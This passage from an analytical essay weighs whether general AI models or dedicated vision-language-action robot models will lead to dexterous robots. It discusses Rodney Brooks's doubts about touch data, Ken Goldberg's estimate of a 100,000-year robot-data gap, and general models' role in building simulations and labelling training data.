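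Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. They usually learn to react directly to the latest sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Argon's `move_until_contact` command works a little like the human approach.

Brooks's criticism applies to VLAs as well as general models. He objects to training humanoids on video, or on teleoperation with little sense of force, and WIRED reports that Google trained Gemini Robotics 2 on teleoperation, video examples and simulation. If he is right, today's VLAs won't become truly dexterous either. His argument supports a lasting division between general and robot models only if touch data has to come from each kind of robot hand. That seems fairly likely, because touch sensors differ in number, position and what they measure, while pictures from different cameras are much more alike.

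Some recent results count against the strongest version of Brooks's view, such as Physical Intelligence's camera-only key insertion and version 2.5's perfect score at serving pastry. But his forecast is about profitability, which laboratory success rates don't measure. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune in February that Brooks considered the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking." Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

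Delay is a separate reason to keep some control on the robot, and Parada cites it for On-Device 2. Distance adds little to the delay. A round trip through optical fiber to a data center 1,000 kilometers away takes about 10 milliseconds, a small part of the quarter second the first Gemini Robotics VLA needed to respond. Most of the rest is probably computing time, which faster chips can reduce. A lost connection is a more lasting problem, especially for a humanoid in the middle of a step.

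The onboard computer could still run a small general model, such as the Gemma models that Google used to build On-Device 2. On-Device 2 is a robot model because of its training, not because it runs on a robot. The counterargument is that a network small enough for a robot can't do as many things well, so its limited capacity is better used for movement than for abilities like writing essays.

The case for keeping robot models separate permanently is weaker for planning, which hardly depends on touch or balance. A separate planner could remain in use because it is cheap to run, fast and well tested for safety around people. SiliconANGLE notes that many humanoids already combine a planner with a VLA, so the arrangement evidently suits other companies too. Even so, the planner may not always need robot training.

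If Google retired the ER line and directed developers to a general Gemini model, the division between general and robot models would have ended for planning. For motor control, the clearest evidence against the division would be a general model that, without robot training or ready-made grasps, sealed a ziplock bag as reliably and quickly as Google's VLA.

### The shortage of robot data

A general model can learn from text and pictures already on the internet, but robot training needs video matched with the commands that moved the robot, and very little of it exists. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest reported collection of teleoperation data contained about one year of data and had taken somewhat less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot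 data as vision-language data would take about 100,000 years.

The estimate depends on how many robots are recording. If D is the number of years of data needed, N the number of robots and u the share of the time each one records useful data, the collection takes

T = D / (N × u)

years. With 10,000 robots recording around the clock, 100,000 years of data would take ten years to collect. At eight hours a day, it would take 30.

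Robots may also need far less than 100,000 years of data. Google's VLAs start with Gemini's general knowledge, so the robot data mainly teaches them how to move. The first Gemini Robotics learned useful skills from thousands of hours of teleoperation, and a year is only about 8,800 hours. Nobody knows how much more data reliable dexterity will take, so the 100,000-year figure is better read as an illustration of the shortage than as a forecast.

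Goldberg considers filling the gap with human video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but software can't accurately recover the three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects from a flat picture. He doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. The best evidence against his view so far is Figure's large gain from recordings of human behavior, although those recordings may have been much better suited to training than ordinary internet videos.

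He has more hope for data from robots doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The data improves the machines, which can then take on related jobs and collect more data. Waymo's robot taxis benefit from the same cycle. But package-sorting data contains little about other tasks, such as folding trousers, and a general-purpose robot needs varied data as well as a large amount of it.

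Google might eventually collect varied data this way. The Next Web reported in July that more than 100 trusted testers were working with the company, and 凤凰网 reported that version 2.5 was available to its robotics partners by November. Google doesn't seem to have said whether it trains its models on data from testers' or partners' robots. If it does, or starts to, each new customer could improve the VLA in a way that would be hard for a company with only a general model to match.

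Goldberg recommends combining learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering" to get robots into paid work sooner. Such engineering includes calculating the joint angles that put a hand in a given place and planning a path around obstacles. Engineers can test, repair or replace each part separately. Argon's harness for the mug task fits this description well.

Goldberg's argument therefore supports a division of labor for the next few years but not permanently, because he expects end-to-end learning to eventually overtake the engineered parts. He repeated his warning about the data shortage in January 2026, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), before the general models' large gains that autumn. Those gains relied mostly on harnesses and written programs, so they mainly show a way around the shortage for some tasks.

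### Why general models might mainly develop robot models

If a lack of data is holding VLAs back, a general model could be most useful for producing that data. Argon can already build simulations, label recordings and diagnose failures, and its slow replies and high price matter much less for these tasks than on a working robot.

Google's use of Argon in developing version 2.5 fits this prediction, but it is an inference that development will be Argon's main role. Rao described four uses, starting with robot control, followed by building simulations, understanding physical scenes, and research, but he didn't rank them by importance.

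Goldberg's doubts about simulation are a serious problem for this view. He writes that simulated practice works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny changes in shape and on friction from surface details too small to measure easily. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. If Argon's simulations contain such errors, producing thousands of simulations will mostly repeat the errors.

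The cornhole throw was fairly easy to simulate, because contact between the hand and the bag stops mattering after the release. Plugging in a charger is much harder to simulate, but the model in the ACE-CaP experiment wrote a working program once it could test on the real robot as well as in simulation. A general model can therefore be useful with an imperfect simulation, as long as it can compare the results with reality and correct them. Labeling avoids the problem because it uses recordings from real robots.

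Another difficulty is that a general model used to help develop robots may also come to plan their actions. A model that can explain from a recording why a robot dropped a cup could do the same during the task if it became fast enough, and it would then be working as a planner. One reply is that Google could train a smaller model to imitate the large one's answers, much as it did for the first Gemini Robotics VLA. The robot would then gain the large model's abilities, while the large model would still be used only in development.

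This reply is more convincing for factories than for homes. Developers can prepare a small model for most of what will happen in a factory, but a robot in a home may need to query a large model while it works.

Robot companies' spending could test the prediction that general models will mainly help develop robots. The prediction would be wrong if companies came to spend more on general models to operate their robots than to train them. It would also be weaker if a controlled comparison showed that Argon's simulations and labels made no difference to how well a VLA handled objects.
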